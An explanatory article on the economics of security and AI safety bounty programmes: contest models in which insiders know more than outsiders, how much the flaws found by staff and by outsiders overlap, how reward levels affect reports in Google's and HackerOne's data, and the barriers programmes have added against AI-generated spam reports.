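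*Information in Tullock Contests* (Aiche, Einy and colleagues, 2017) shows that in a two-person contest the better-informed person may work more or less than her rival on average, depending on how quickly extra effort gets harder. For people who search in their spare time, the tenth hour in a day is probably harder than the first, so the equal split between Ana and Ben is not a forecast.

### When the greatest effort always wins

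In a lottery contest, someone who works less can still win. Some contests reward effort more reliably, such as a leaderboard whose top prize goes to whoever makes the most successful attacks. In the extreme case, the person who puts in the most effort always wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction, because effort is the bid and nobody gets it back, but only the highest bidder gets the prize.

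Wärneryd (2013) found in *Common-value contests with asymmetric information* that the informed and uninformed sides win equally often under this rule. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2013) give the full equilibrium in *Common-Value All-Pay Auctions with Asymmetric Information*. Each person has to be unpredictable, because a rival who could predict their effort could win by spending slightly more. With prizes of $4,000 and $16,000, Ben spends a random amount between zero and $2,000 half the time and between $2,000 and $10,000 the other half. Ana chooses from the lower range when the prize is small and from the upper range when it is large. The table compares the two kinds of contest.

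| | Lottery, neither knows | Lottery, only Ana knows | Greatest effort wins, neither knows | Greatest effort wins, only Ana knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | $5,000 | $4,500 | $10,000 | $7,000 |
| Ben's chance of winning | 50% | 56% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben's chance of winning a large prize | 50% | 37.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Ben's expected gain | $2,500 | $2,250 | $0 | $0 |
| Ana's expected gain | $2,500 | $3,250 | $0 | $3,000 |

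The stricter rule gets more effort from both of them here, but it leaves Ben with nothing to gain, so even a small burden, such as spending an afternoon learning the rules, could keep him away. Einy and colleagues show that when several people can be ranked by how much they know, there is an equilibrium in which only the two best informed take part. A sponsor who lets two employees with the same knowledge compete for such a prize might therefore get plenty of effort but no outsiders.

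The stricter rule doesn't always produce more effort. In a variation by Einy and colleagues where the prize is large only a quarter of the time, the lottery contest produces more effort if the large prize is more than about 54 times the small one.

Einy and colleagues show that a limit on effort can even reverse the insider's advantage. Suppose a rule restricts each person to $3,000 worth of effort, perhaps by limiting the number of attempts, and a tie gives each an even chance of winning. In one equilibrium, Ben always spends $3,000. Ana can't outspend him, and matching him for an even chance at $4,000 would lose her money on average, so she competes only for the large prize. Ben expects to gain $3,000 and Ana $2,500. Ben does better because Ana leaves the small prize to him, knowing that he will spend $3,000 whatever the prize is.

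### Prizes that may be worth nothing

A report can also earn nothing, for example because staff decide the problem is outside the programme's scope. This possibility can drive outsiders away completely.

Suppose the prize is worth *v* with probability *p* and nothing otherwise, and all *k* insiders know which. They spend nothing on a worthless prize. If no outsiders take part, the insiders' total effort on a prize worth *v* is *v*(*k* − 1)/*k*, by the same reasoning that led Ana and Ben to spend half the value of the prize between them.

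Now consider an outsider who is thinking of joining. Her first dollar buys a share of the prize equal to 1 divided by the insiders' total effort, but only if the prize is real. She can therefore expect to win

*pv* ÷ [*v*(*k* − 1)/*k*] = *pk*/(*k* − 1).

The dollar is worth spending only if this is greater than 1, so outsiders stay out once the number of insiders, *k*, reaches 1/(1 − *p*). Two insiders are enough to keep them out if half of all prizes are real, but it takes ten if 90% are real.

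Neither the size of the prize nor the number of outsiders affects this threshold. Doubling the reward will get more effort from insiders, but it won't bring any outsiders back.

The result agrees with *Multi-player contests with asymmetric information* (Wärneryd, 2012), which proves that if the prize may be worth zero, every uninformed participant drops out once there are enough informed ones. If the prize always has a positive value, everyone takes part, because the insiders' total effort on any prize is less than its value. An outsider's first dollar of effort then adds more than a dollar to her expected winnings, whatever the prize is worth. When some prizes are worthless, the effort she spends on them is lost.

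Outsiders cut their spending well before they drop out. The table shows how much a single outsider would spend when a real prize is worth $10,000 and, for comparison, how much she would spend against the same number of rivals if nobody knew whether the prize was real.

| Rivals | 50% of prizes real, rivals know | 50% real, nobody knows | 90% real, rivals know | 90% real, nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
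| 1 | $1,111 | $1,250 | $2,244 | $2,250 |
| 2 | $0 | $1,111 | $1,837 | $2,000 |
| 5 | $0 | $694 | $744 | $1,250 |
| 9 | $0 | $450 | $98 | $810 |
| 10 | $0 | $413 | $0 | $744 |

One insider hardly affects the outsider's effort when most prizes are real, but nine insiders reduce it by almost 90% compared with nine uninformed rivals.

The sponsor could bring outsiders back by making sure that no prize is worthless. Suppose half of the prizes are worth $10,000 and the sponsor promises $500 for the winning report even if it is out of scope. With two insiders, an outsider would then spend about $350 instead of nothing, still a small part of the roughly $5,300 that the three would spend in total on a $10,000 prize. Reducing the number of out-of-scope prizes would probably help more. If 90% of prizes were worth $10,000, the same outsider would spend $1,837.

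### What a published pay table changes

Many bounty programmes publish what they pay for different kinds of flaw. This removes much of the insider's advantage, which falls quickly as the range of possible prizes narrows. In each row of the next table, Ana and Ben compete in a lottery contest for a prize that averages $10,000. Where a row has two possible prizes, the two are equally likely and only Ana knows which one is on offer.

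| Possible prizes | Ben's effort | Total effort | Ben's expected gain | Ana's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| $9,000 or $11,000 | $2,494 | $4,987 | $2,494 | $2,519 |
| $4,000 or $16,000 | $2,250 | $4,500 | $2,250 | $3,250 |
| $0 or $20,000 | $2,222 | $4,444 | $1,111 | $4,444 |

If Ben knows from a pay table that a certain kind of flaw earns between $9,000 and $11,000, Ana's lead is only about $25. The sponsor can therefore get most of the benefit without publishing exact amounts.

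But even with a pay table, Ben doesn't know how staff will classify his report. OpenAI's safety bounty requires plausible and material harm, and two reasonable people could disagree about whether a behaviour qualifies. If the table offers $20,000 for a serious flaw and nothing for a minor one, Ben is still in the last row, because he doesn't know which amount his report would earn. An employee who has seen the company judge similar cases can avoid the reports it would reject. Sponsors who want outsiders to take part should therefore explain scope and severity as carefully as they set the amounts.

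Some contests give insiders little advantage in knowing what a flaw is worth. In Gray Swan's contest, the organisers announced the targets and the rules for dividing the prize money. Neither participants nor the developers' staff could have known in advance how much a successful attack would earn from the shared pool.

The lottery contest is a reasonable model of a bounty in one respect. A bounty is usually a race to report a flaw first, and Einy and colleagues cite earlier work showing that some patent races are strategically equivalent to lottery contests. The model fits less well in other ways. In a bounty, it's possible that nobody finds anything, and Ana may not know the prize before she starts, because a flaw's severity often becomes clear only after someone has worked out what it can do. And if there are many flaws, she can choose the valuable ones without competing with Ben. Ben would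 still be left mostly with small prizes, but he would have less reason to worry about wasted effort.

### What people do in experiments

Rentschler tested the lottery contest with students at Texas A&M University. They competed in pairs for thirty rounds, with a new opponent each round. The prize was equally likely to be anywhere between 25 and 225 experimental dollars, which the students could exchange for cash at 160 to the US dollar. In one version, neither student knew the prize's value. In the other, one student in each pair received an estimate within 8 experimental dollars of the true value. Fifty students took part in each version.

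| | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Total spending, neither informed | 62.50 | 96.76 |
| Total spending, one informed | 56.13 | 95.97 |
| Average gain, neither informed | 31.25 | 9.39 |
| Average gain, informed person | 31.20 | 22.72 |
| Average gain, uninformed person | 29.72 | −3.16 |

As theory predicts, the informed students earned more than their uninformed rivals and more than students in pairs where neither was informed. The uninformed students did worse than they would have against an equally uninformed rival. But the students spent far more than predicted, about 71% more when one of them was informed, and the uninformed ones lost money on average. Averaged over all possible prizes, the informed student's lead was about 26, compared with a predicted lead of about 7.

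Rentschler found no sign that one-sided information reduced total spending. The predicted fall was only about 10%, though, and overspending could easily have hidden it.

The informed students also bid more recklessly. About 34% of their bids were so high that they could expect to lose money even against a rival who followed the theory, compared with 8% of the uninformed students' bids. By the last rounds, the uninformed students had almost stopped making such bids, but many of the informed students had not. The informed students overspent most when the prize was small and they should have spent little or nothing. Rentschler attributes this to overconfidence in the value of private information. If employees behave the same way, outsiders can't count on winning the small prizes that insiders should leave alone.

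Results are mixed for contests in which the greatest effort wins. In Rentschler's version, average spending was 95 when one person was informed, a little above the predicted 88, and slightly below the prediction when neither was informed. *Valuation Structure in Incomplete Information Contests*, an experiment published in *Public Choice*, found average spending above the equilibrium level. Many participants spent very little, while others spent a great deal. When the prize had a common value, people often spent more than the prize was worth on average to a winner, so they could expect to lose money even if they won.

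Real participants may search harder than the model predicts, which would help a sponsor. But the students were spending from a starting balance of $20 over about two hours, and none of them ran out. Someone who loses weeks of work to better-informed rivals can give up bounty hunting, so a programme that relies on people putting in too much effort may find it hard to keep them.

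## Do insiders and outsiders find different flaws?

Insiders who know what a flaw is worth can earn more than outsiders, but a sponsor still gains from admitting outsiders if they find flaws that staff would miss. The gain depends less on the outsiders' skill than on how much their findings overlap with the staff's.

### Why overlap matters more than skill

Suppose a system has a flaw. The developer's staff have a 60% chance of finding it, and a group of outsiders has a 30% chance. The chance that someone finds it is

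0.6 + 0.3 − (the chance that both find it).

If staff have a 0.6 chance of finding a flaw and outsiders have a 0.3 chance, the chance that both find it could be anything from zero to 0.3. It is zero if the two groups never find the same flaw. If the searches are independent, meaning that outsiders are equally likely to find the flaw whether or not staff do, the chance is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. It is 0.3 if outsiders find only what staff also find, in which case they add nothing.

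| How the searches overlap | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Outsiders' chance of finding it if staff miss it | Share of outsiders' finds that staff also make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders find only what staff find | 0.60 | 0% | 100% |
| The searches are independent | 0.72 | 30% | 60% |
| The two groups never coincide | 0.90 | 75% | 0% |

Recruiting better outsiders may not help. In the first row, raising their chance of success from 30% to 50% leaves the overall chance at 60%. A weaker group with a 10% chance would raise it to 70% if it found only what staff missed.

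Overlap also affects whether outsiders take part. Suppose staff search first and remove the flaws they find, and outsiders then compete for a $10,000 prize. As a group, the outsiders can expect to win nothing in the first row, $1,200 in the second and $3,000 in the third. The earlier calculation, in which better staff drove outsiders away from a bounty, assumed independent searches. A staff search does not discourage outsiders at all if the two groups never find the same flaws, but no prize is large enough to attract outsiders who can find only what staff find.

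Staff and outsiders can find many of the same flaws even without contact, because some flaws are easy for everyone. Suppose staff find 90% of easy flaws and 30% of hard ones, outsiders find 50% and 10%, and half of all flaws are easy. On average, staff find 60% and outsiders 30%. Together they find 66%, rather than the 72% expected if their finds were independent, because both do best on the easy flaws. They find more together when different flaws are easy for each group. If half of the flaws come from the training process, where staff find 90% and outsiders 10%, and the other half appear in everyday use, where staff find 30% and outsiders 50%, together they find 78%.

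### Looking in different places

People can also reduce the overlap by choosing where to look. *Social Welfare in Search Games with Asymmetric Information* (Bavly, Heller and Schreiber, 2022) studies this choice in a game where a single prize lies in one of several places. Each player has private information that rules out some of the places, and chooses a limited number of the others to search. Everyone searches once, at the same time. A player who finds the prize may earn less if others find it too, but society gains the same amount whether one player finds it or several do. Similarly, a sponsor that wants to know about a flaw learns of it whether one person finds it or several do.

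For example, suppose a flaw affects an AI model in one of four settings, all equally likely: English speech, English text, French speech or French text. Ana, who works for the developer, knows from internal tests whether the flaw is in speech or text. Ben, an outsider, knows from users' complaints whether it is in English or French. Each has time to test one setting. If each chooses at random between the two settings that remain possible, at least one of them finds the flaw 75% of the time.

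They can do better without telling each other anything. Ana tests English speech if she knows the flaw is in speech, and French text if she knows it is in text. Ben tests English text if he knows the flaw is in English, and French speech if he knows it is in French. One of them finds the flaw wherever it is. Neither has a reason to change plans, since whoever switched would be testing a setting the other already covers and would have to share the prize.

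Two employees who both knew whether the flaw was in speech or text could do equally well if each searched a different language. So in this example, different knowledge helps only if it leads people to look in different places.

### When self-interest divides the work well

Bavly and colleagues give two conditions under which self-interested searchers can achieve the best result the sponsor could hope for. Both apply to the places that a searcher cannot rule out from what she knows.

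The first is ordinal consistency, which means that a searcher's expected reward ranks the areas in the same order as their expected value to society. Suppose the flaw has a 25% chance of being in one area, where it would be worth $20,000 to the sponsor, and a 75% chance of being in another, where it would be worth $10,000. The sponsor should want a lone searcher to choose the second area, where the expected value is $7,500 rather than $5,000. But if it pays $4,000 for a flaw in the first area and $1,000 for one in the second, the searcher expects to earn $1,000 in the first and $750 in the second, and so chooses the first.

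The second condition, solitary-search dominance, is that a player would always rather search any place alone than share another place or leave some of her search capacity unused. If people who find the same flaw split the prize equally, this means that no place can be more than twice as attractive as another. Searching must also take little enough effort that a player always thinks it worthwhile when she has a place to herself.

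When both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium that gives society the best result players can achieve without sharing what they know. Suppose the players start with plans that achieve this result, and one at a time they change their plans whenever they would gain. If a player leaves a place that someone else is also searching, that place is still covered. If she leaves a place where she is alone, the second condition means she must be moving to an empty one, and the first means the new place is worth at least as much to society. No change makes society worse off, and Bavly and colleagues prove that some sequence of such changes ends in an equilibrium.

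A sponsor can break the second condition by paying generously when more than one person reports the same flaw. Suppose a flaw has a two-thirds chance of being in one area and a one-third chance of being in another, and Ana and Ben, who know nothing more, each search one area. If they split a $9,000 prize when both find the flaw, each expects $3,000 from sharing the likelier area and $3,000 from searching the other alone, so they can divide the areas and neither gains by switching. If the sponsor instead pays each of them $5,400 when both find the flaw, each expects $3,600 from sharing the likelier area. Both then search there, and nobody finds the flaw in the third of cases where it is in the other area.

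Under the two conditions, adding players never lowers the best equilibrium result, so the sponsor should admit everyone. Gersbach and colleagues found that a larger crowd can do worse, but in their model other searchers can make the search too expensive for someone to attempt. In the search game, a player who has a place to herself can always cover her costs. The argument for admitting everyone is therefore stronger when a system has many separate parts to test than when everyone must look in the same spot.

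But worse equilibria can also occur. Bavly and colleagues give an example with four equally likely places where both conditions hold. In one equilibrium the players always find the prize, and in another they miss it a quarter of the time. The researchers suggest that the organiser could recommend where each player should look. It would not have to enforce the recommendations, because no player would gain by ignoring them if the others followed them.

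The order of searching matters too. In another of their examples, the prize has a 35% chance of being in the first place, 33% in the second and 32% in the third. Ben knows only these figures, while Ana knows whether the prize is in the first place. Searching is free, and each can search one place. If they search at the same time, they can always find the prize: Ben searches the second place, and Ana searches the first if the prize is there and the third if it isn't. If Ben goes first, he chooses the first place because it is the likeliest. Ana then searches the second, nobody searches the third, and they find the prize only 68% of the time. By the same reasoning, they would always find it if Ana went first, because if she skipped the first place, Ben could search whichever of the other two she had left. Staff usually test a system before outsiders see it, but outsiders can cover what staff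 haven't tested only if they have some idea of where staff have looked.

### Where to put a bonus

Bavly and colleagues show that when people neglect part of a system, paying more for flaws in an area they already search can be better than paying more for flaws in the neglected part.

In their example, the flaw is in one of four areas, which could be a model's handling of text (44% chance), speech (21%), images (20%) and software tools (15%). Ana can tell whether the flaw is in text. Ben can tell only whether it is in one of the first two areas or one of the last two. Each can search one area, and they split the prize, say $10,000, if both find the flaw.

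Ana searches text when she knows the flaw is in text, and speech when she knows it isn't. Ben searches text or images, depending on what he knows. Nobody searches tools, so they miss the flaw when it is there and find it 85% of the time overall.

Ana and Ben would always find the flaw if Ben searched speech instead of text, freeing Ana to search tools instead of speech. But Ben wouldn't stay in speech, because when he knows that the flaw is in text or speech, he expects $3,385 from sharing text with Ana and $3,231 from having speech to himself. A $500 bonus for flaws in speech raises the second figure to $3,392, just enough to keep him there, and costs the sponsor $105 on average.

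No bonus for the neglected area, large or small, solves this problem. The table extends the example to bonuses for flaws in tools, assuming that neither person chooses at random.

| Bonus | Areas that someone searches | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text, speech, images | 85% |
| $500 for speech | All four, or the same three as before | 100% or 85% |
| $2,000 for tools | Text, speech, images | 85% |
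| $5,000 for tools | Text, tools, and either speech or images | 80% or 79% |
| $20,000 for tools | Text, tools | 59% |

A small bonus for tools changes nothing. A larger one draws one person to tools but leaves nobody searching an area more likely to contain a flaw, and a very large one draws both people to tools. Even the $500 bonus for speech makes the better division of work possible but not certain, so the sponsor would probably need to recommend that division as well.

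The sponsor could work out the right bonus here only because it knew what Ana and Ben each believed. A real sponsor would know much less, and Bavly and colleagues leave open how to get the best result at the lowest cost. But a real sponsor can see which areas produce duplicate reports. If outsiders keep reporting problems that staff already know about, a small increase in pay for the outsiders' second-choice area may be enough to get some of them to look there instead.

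A flat bonus for any valid finding can also sometimes help spread people across areas. Suppose one area has a 10% chance of containing the flaw and pays $5,000, and another has a 20% chance and pays $1,000. The expected rewards are $500 and $200, so far apart that two people would both choose the first area. Adding $1,000 to each prize changes the expected rewards to $600 and $400, which makes the second area worthwhile for one of them.

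### Who solves the problems that defeat company staff?

Science contests provide some evidence that outsiders can succeed where staff have failed. InnoCentive runs a website where companies post research problems and offer a cash prize for a solution. *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) studied 166 problems posted there by 26 firms. The firms' scientists had already tried to solve most of them, in some cases for several years. People outside the firms solved 49, or 29.5%.

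That success rate would be hard to explain if outsiders could solve only what staff could, but it doesn't show that their abilities were very different. The rate would be similar if outsiders could solve about 30% of the problems staff found hard and about 30% of those staff found easy, which companies had no reason to post. The companies also chose which unsolved problems to post, and may have picked those that seemed most likely to suit outsiders.

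On average, 241 people opened the full description of a problem and about 10 submitted a solution. In one case, toxicologists could not explain a pathology found in a research programme, even after the laboratory had consulted outside specialists. A scientist with a doctorate in protein crystallography solved the problem using methods common in her own field. Among winners, 72.5% said their answer drew at least partly on existing solutions, either their own or other people's.

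Jeppesen and Lakhani also asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem was from their own field, on a scale from 1 (inside it) to 7 (outside it). They received 320 complete responses, including 39 from winners. Each additional point on this scale raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. This estimate was significant only at the 10% level, and the relationship weakened further when they left out people who had worked in teams.

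Jeppesen and Lakhani used gender as a second measure of distance, because women have often been excluded from the scientific establishment. Among those who responded, 7 of 32 women had won, compared with 32 of 288 men. With so few female winners, the difference is uncertain, and the researchers acknowledge that it may reflect who chose to enter. Women were less likely to submit a solution, perhaps because they did so only when confident of it.

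A later study of the same website, *Knowledge Distance, Cognitive Search, and Creativity* (Acar and van den Ende, 2016), analysed 230 solutions to scientific problems, using the same seven-point question. Distance from the field had no significant effect on winning on its own. It helped people who worked hard and concentrated on a few areas of knowledge. People close to the field did better when they worked hard and drew on many areas. The odds ratio for the interaction of distance, effort and variety was 0.48 (p = 0.008). A ratio below 1 means that the benefit of distance for people who worked hard shrank as they drew on more areas.

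The two studies' findings are more consistent on effort. Winners in Jeppesen and Lakhani's survey reported spending about 112 hours on their solution, compared with 33 for everyone else. Acar and van den Ende found that people who spent more time were more likely to win, with an odds ratio of 3.45 (p = 0.013). An outsider's fresh view is therefore unlikely to be enough unless the rewards justify weeks of work.

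Everyone who entered was outside the company that posted the problem, so neither study compared outsiders with employees. The studies measured how far entrants were from a scientific field, and an outsider can be closer to the relevant field than an AI developer's staff, as the chemical engineer Andrew White was when he tested GPT-4. The results support inviting people with different training, but they don't show that people do better because they work somewhere else. A developer could get some of the same benefit by hiring a chemist.

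### Measuring the overlap

Companies keep detailed records of what outsiders find through bug bounties. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) uses Google's records for 2023 and 2024. In the programmes where Google raised its rewards, 487 outside researchers found 957 distinct bugs. Google's engineers assessed each report and merged bugs that had the same underlying cause, so the figures measure how much outsiders found, but they don't show how many of those bugs Google's staff would have caught without them. Reports of high-value bugs increased after the rise in rewards, but staff might have found some of the extra bugs a month later. In that case, Google gained a month to fix them before someone else exploited them.

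Records of duplicates can also be misleading, because staff usually search before release and outsiders afterwards. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and staff find and fix 60 before the bounty opens. If outsiders can find 30% of any set of flaws, they find 12 of the remaining 40. All 12 are new to the company, which might conclude that outsiders find completely different flaws from staff. But if both groups had tested the original system, outsiders would have found 30 flaws, and staff would have found 18 of those too.

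A developer could measure how much the flaws found by staff and outsiders overlap by having both groups test the same version at the same time. The groups would not share results, and the developer would not fix anything, until both had finished. Both groups would need similar amounts of time, or the developer might mistake a difference in effort for a difference in ability. If outsiders normally receive less information than staff, the developer should keep that difference, since extra access would change what outsiders could find.

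The overlap between the flaws that staff and outsiders find can be used to estimate how many remain, though the estimate may be unreliable. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way, by catching and marking some animals, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. If staff find 60 flaws, outsiders find 30 and 18 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 30 / 18, or 100. The two groups have found 72 between them, so an estimated 28 remain.

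This works only if the searches are independent. In the earlier case where both groups do best on easy flaws, 24 of a system's 100 flaws would appear on both lists. The formula would give a total of 75, leaving 9 still to be found, when the real number was 34. If the groups were good at finding different kinds of flaws, only 6 might appear on both lists, and the formula would give a total of 300 instead of 100.

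Planted flaws could also help here, because the developer would know how many there were. If staff and outsiders both missed the same ones, the developer would have a reason to look for a third group of testers. The planted flaws would need to resemble real ones closely enough for the results to be useful.

An AI developer must also decide when two reports describe the same flaw. Software engineers can often trace two failures to the same mistake in the code. With an AI model, staff may know that it sometimes imitates a user's voice, while an outsider discovers a phrase that makes it do so every time. An attacker could use that phrase, and staff did not know about it, but it is a new flaw only if the developer counts ways of causing a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. The developer should settle this before the test starts, because the choice could change both the measured overlap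 and who gets paid.

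## How do outside researchers respond to higher pay and to entry barriers?

Outsiders may find flaws that staff miss, but only if they think the search is worth their time. Evidence from software bug bounties suggests that higher pay brings in slightly more reports overall and many more of the most valuable ones. Barriers to entry discourage people who would report a flaw but have little effect on people who would exploit it.

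### Google's pay rise

Google's main bug bounty programme kept roughly the same rewards from 2013 until July 2024, when the highest reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010. Google wanted more reports about its most sensitive applications and hardly changed rewards for the least important ones. Wang and colleagues compared the number of bugs that outside researchers found each month before and after the increase. Their main analysis stops in December 2024, before other companies raised their own rewards and AI tools for writing bug reports became popular.

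Elasticity in the table is the percentage rise in bugs divided by the percentage rise in Google's average reward, so an elasticity of 0.21 means that doubling the reward brings in about 21% more bugs. Staff label reports of exceptional quality "high merit". The approximate figures in the last row are calculated from other numbers in the study.

| Type of bug | Bugs a month before | Bugs a month after | Change in bugs | Change in average reward | Elasticity |
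|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | +37% | +177% | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | +55% | +230% | 0.24 |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | +211% | +157% | 1.34 |
| In the most sensitive applications | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about +900% | about +120% | 7.24 |

The evidence that pay caused the change is strongest for the most sensitive applications. Wang and colleagues tested for a sudden jump in July 2024, rather than a trend already under way. For these applications, they found a jump of 2.3 bugs a month (p = 0.028). For all bugs, the estimate was 10 more a month, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 8 fewer to 28 more. The overall increase also disappeared when they excluded bugs in Google's cloud products, which got a separate programme that October, but the increases in high-merit bugs and in bugs in sensitive applications remained. There was no significant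 rise in any type of bug in two other Google programmes, whose rewards had not changed.

The exact elasticities are much less certain. The figure of 7.24 is based on a few dozen bugs at most, and its confidence interval runs from 2.2 to 32.4. The average reward is also an imperfect measure of pay, because it rises both when Google pays more for the same bug and when researchers find more valuable bugs. In the two comparison programmes, the average reward rose by 76% with no substantial change in the pay table. The overall elasticity of 0.21 may therefore understate how strongly researchers responded to the new table.

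Researchers seem to have changed where they looked. Bugs in Google's ordinary applications fell from about 29% of the total to 14%, even though Google had raised many of the rewards for those too. Bavly and colleagues' search game predicts this kind of shift when one area becomes much more attractive than another. Some of the shift could also come from labelling, since the new pay table defined its categories differently. Higher pay had little more effect on reports of severe bugs in general than on reports of all bugs.

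### Old hands and newcomers

The extra valuable bugs came from both existing and new researchers. Researchers who had taken part before July 2024 contributed significantly more high-merit bugs and bugs in sensitive applications than they had in earlier periods. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of them could always have found such bugs but didn't think the old rates justified the effort.

The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same after the pay rise, and most of them never found a bug. But a small group who joined after the rise found more bugs in their first six months than earlier newcomers had. None of this group had moved from another Google programme, though some may have left other companies' programmes. They may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers or worked harder because the pay was higher.

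Wang and colleagues know of no other large programme that raised its rewards when Google did, so Google became more attractive relative to its rivals. If several AI developers raised their rewards together, they would compete for the same small group of experts, and each could expect to gain less than Google did.

Wang and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing researchers into professionals, for whom bounties are an important source of income, and people who come across bugs while using Google's products. Someone who notices a bug by chance needs enough money to make writing a report worthwhile, but paying more won't help them notice another one. Professionals can respond to higher pay by spending a month on a harder target.

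### Why most studies find a weak response

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, used more than 3,800 monthly records of bounty programmes on HackerOne between 2014 and 2020 to estimate how pay affects the number of valid reports. They found an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2 for a typical programme, which received four valid reports a month. By their estimates, doubling the bounty would bring in about one more report every two months. They conclude that money is not the main motive for most researchers, who may want to gain experience, build a reputation or do good. Ng worked for HackerOne, which benefits if companies with small budgets believe that a bounty will work for them, but Google's overall elasticity of 0.21 is close to the HackerOne estimates.

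The studies are compatible because valuable bugs make up a small share of all reports. Suppose a programme receives 100 reports a month, two of them about serious flaws. It then doubles its rewards, and serious reports rise to six while minor ones stay at 98. Total reports rise by only 4%, an elasticity of 0.04, but serious reports triple.

Sridhar and Ng counted every valid report equally and had no measure of severity, so they think they underestimated how strongly researchers respond to pay. A programme may pay high average bounties because its remaining bugs are severe and hard to find, in which case it would receive few reports despite the high pay. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners care least about pay and the best researchers care most. This is only the managers' impression, but it fits Google's experience.

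Sridhar and Ng also found that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they get older and the easy bugs run out. Programmes at the 75th percentile for age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference when the typical number is four. An older programme may therefore have to raise its rewards, or give researchers something new to test, to keep getting as many reports. Google's later figures may reflect the same problem. Bugs in its most sensitive applications became less frequent again in late 2025, perhaps because researchers had already found the easier ones.

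This evidence suggests that sponsors of safety bounties should put extra money into rewards for the most dangerous flaws. They should judge the result by how many of those flaws people report, since the total number of reports may hardly change.

### A race against attackers

A company that raises its bounty may also stop an attacker from finding a flaw first. *Merchants of vulnerabilities* (Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang, 2024) models this as a race. The company first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for severe and minor flaws. Expert researchers, less skilled researchers and attackers see these choices, then simultaneously decide how hard to search.

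The company wants to maximize profit. Releasing later gives it more time to remove flaws but reduces what it earns from the product. After release, it loses money when attackers exploit a severe flaw, when it pays a bounty, and when users run into unreported minor flaws. An expert who is first to find a severe flaw earns the bounty and gains reputation, while an attacker who is first gets whatever the flaw is worth to a criminal. Everyone else gets nothing, and the burden of searching grows with each person's effort.

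Suppose *n* experts and *m* attackers are looking for a severe flaw that remains at release with probability *K*. Let *B* be an expert's total reward for reporting it, including reputation, and *G* an attacker's gain from exploiting it. An expert chooses effort to maximise

*K* × (the chance of being first) × *B* − the cost of effort,

and an attacker does the same with *G* in place of *B*. If effort of *e*, on a scale from zero to one, costs both sides *ce*²/2, the chance that a given attacker is first to a flaw that exists is

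1/(*n* + *m*) × [1 + *nK*(*G* − *B*) / (*c*(*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1))].

A larger *B* makes attackers less likely to find the flaw first. Suppose two experts and two attackers are looking for a flaw that has a 50% chance of existing. Searching as hard as possible costs $10,000 (*c* = 2 if one unit is $10,000), and an attacker would gain $80,000 from the flaw. If reporting it is worth $40,000, one of the attackers is first 58% of the time. At $80,000 the two sides are equally likely to be first, and at $120,000 the attackers' chance falls to 42%.

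In this version of the model, the higher bounty works only by making experts search harder. Attackers put in the same effort in all three cases. Unlike in Gersbach and colleagues' crowd model, somebody always finds any flaw that exists, so the bounty affects only who finds it first.

The race also gives a company a reason to keep a private programme small. Gal-Or and colleagues show that the company should invite fewer experts than the number of attackers it expects, but more experts as that number rises. If AI tools make searching easier for attackers than for researchers, the company should raise its bounty for severe flaws.

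A less welcome result is that a worthwhile bounty programme makes it profitable to release the software earlier, because the company can leave some of the search for flaws until after release. Gal-Or and colleagues warn that releasing earlier is sensible only if the company can check reports and distribute fixes quickly. They see a bounty as a supplement to internal testing, not a replacement for it.

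### People who could go either way

In Zhou and Hui's model of software bounties, some researchers can become attackers, unlike in the race. Suppose three outsiders could make $2,000, $15,000 and $200,000 by exploiting a flaw, and the company offers $20,000 for reporting it. If they find the flaw, the first two will report it and the third will exploit it.

The person who could make only $2,000 from an attack may not have thought it worth the effort, so the bounty brings in someone new to search on the company's behalf. The person who could make $15,000 might otherwise have attacked. If so, the company gains a searcher and also avoids an attack.

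Although the bounty improves security overall, it may lead the remaining attackers to search harder. The company has fewer attackers to worry about, so it cuts back its own search. If the bounty attracts few new researchers, the remaining attackers face less competition and have more reason to search. If it attracts many, they search less.

Zhou and Hui also explain why a company might pay too little to win over people who are tempted to attack. The company can't tell who they are, so it has to offer everyone the same reward, including people who would never have done harm. As an example of the gap this can leave, Zhou and Hui cite Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it when the highest reward listed in its public programme was $10,000. One remedy is to require more from people who want the full reward. In 2019, Apple's rules offered at most half of the maximum to people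 who demonstrated a flaw without supplying a working exploit.

It is hard to tell how many people choose between reporting a flaw and using it to attack. Sridhar and Ng found that financial companies received about 2.3 fewer valid reports a month than companies in other industries. Some hackers may keep the flaws they find in financial companies to themselves because criminals can easily make money from stolen bank accounts. But financial companies may instead have better security and fewer flaws to report.

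### The flood of AI-generated reports

Pay matters to outsiders, but fear of legal action has also kept some from taking part. In a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top researchers, cited by Sridhar and Ng, nearly a quarter said they had not reported a flaw they found because the company had no policy protecting people who do.

Since 2025, many programmes have added barriers to cope with worthless reports written by AI. A person can now produce a plausible description of a bug in minutes, but someone at the company still has to check it. Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other companies, reported that its queue grew by 334% in three weeks. The maintainers of curl, a widely used open-source tool for transferring data, ended their bounty in January 2026 after receiving a large number of such reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, had acknowledged months earlier that even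 lowering the reward would put off some highly skilled researchers.

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, describe the rules that others have adopted.

| Programme or platform | Date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Code4rena | By 2025 | Limits how many reports a person can submit, according to their past record |
| Immunefi | By October 2025 | Allows new researchers one report every 24 hours until one of their reports earns a payment |
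| Node.js | February 2026 | Blocks new researchers who have no track record on HackerOne |
| Bugcrowd | March 2026 | Permanently bans people who submit low-effort reports in bulk |
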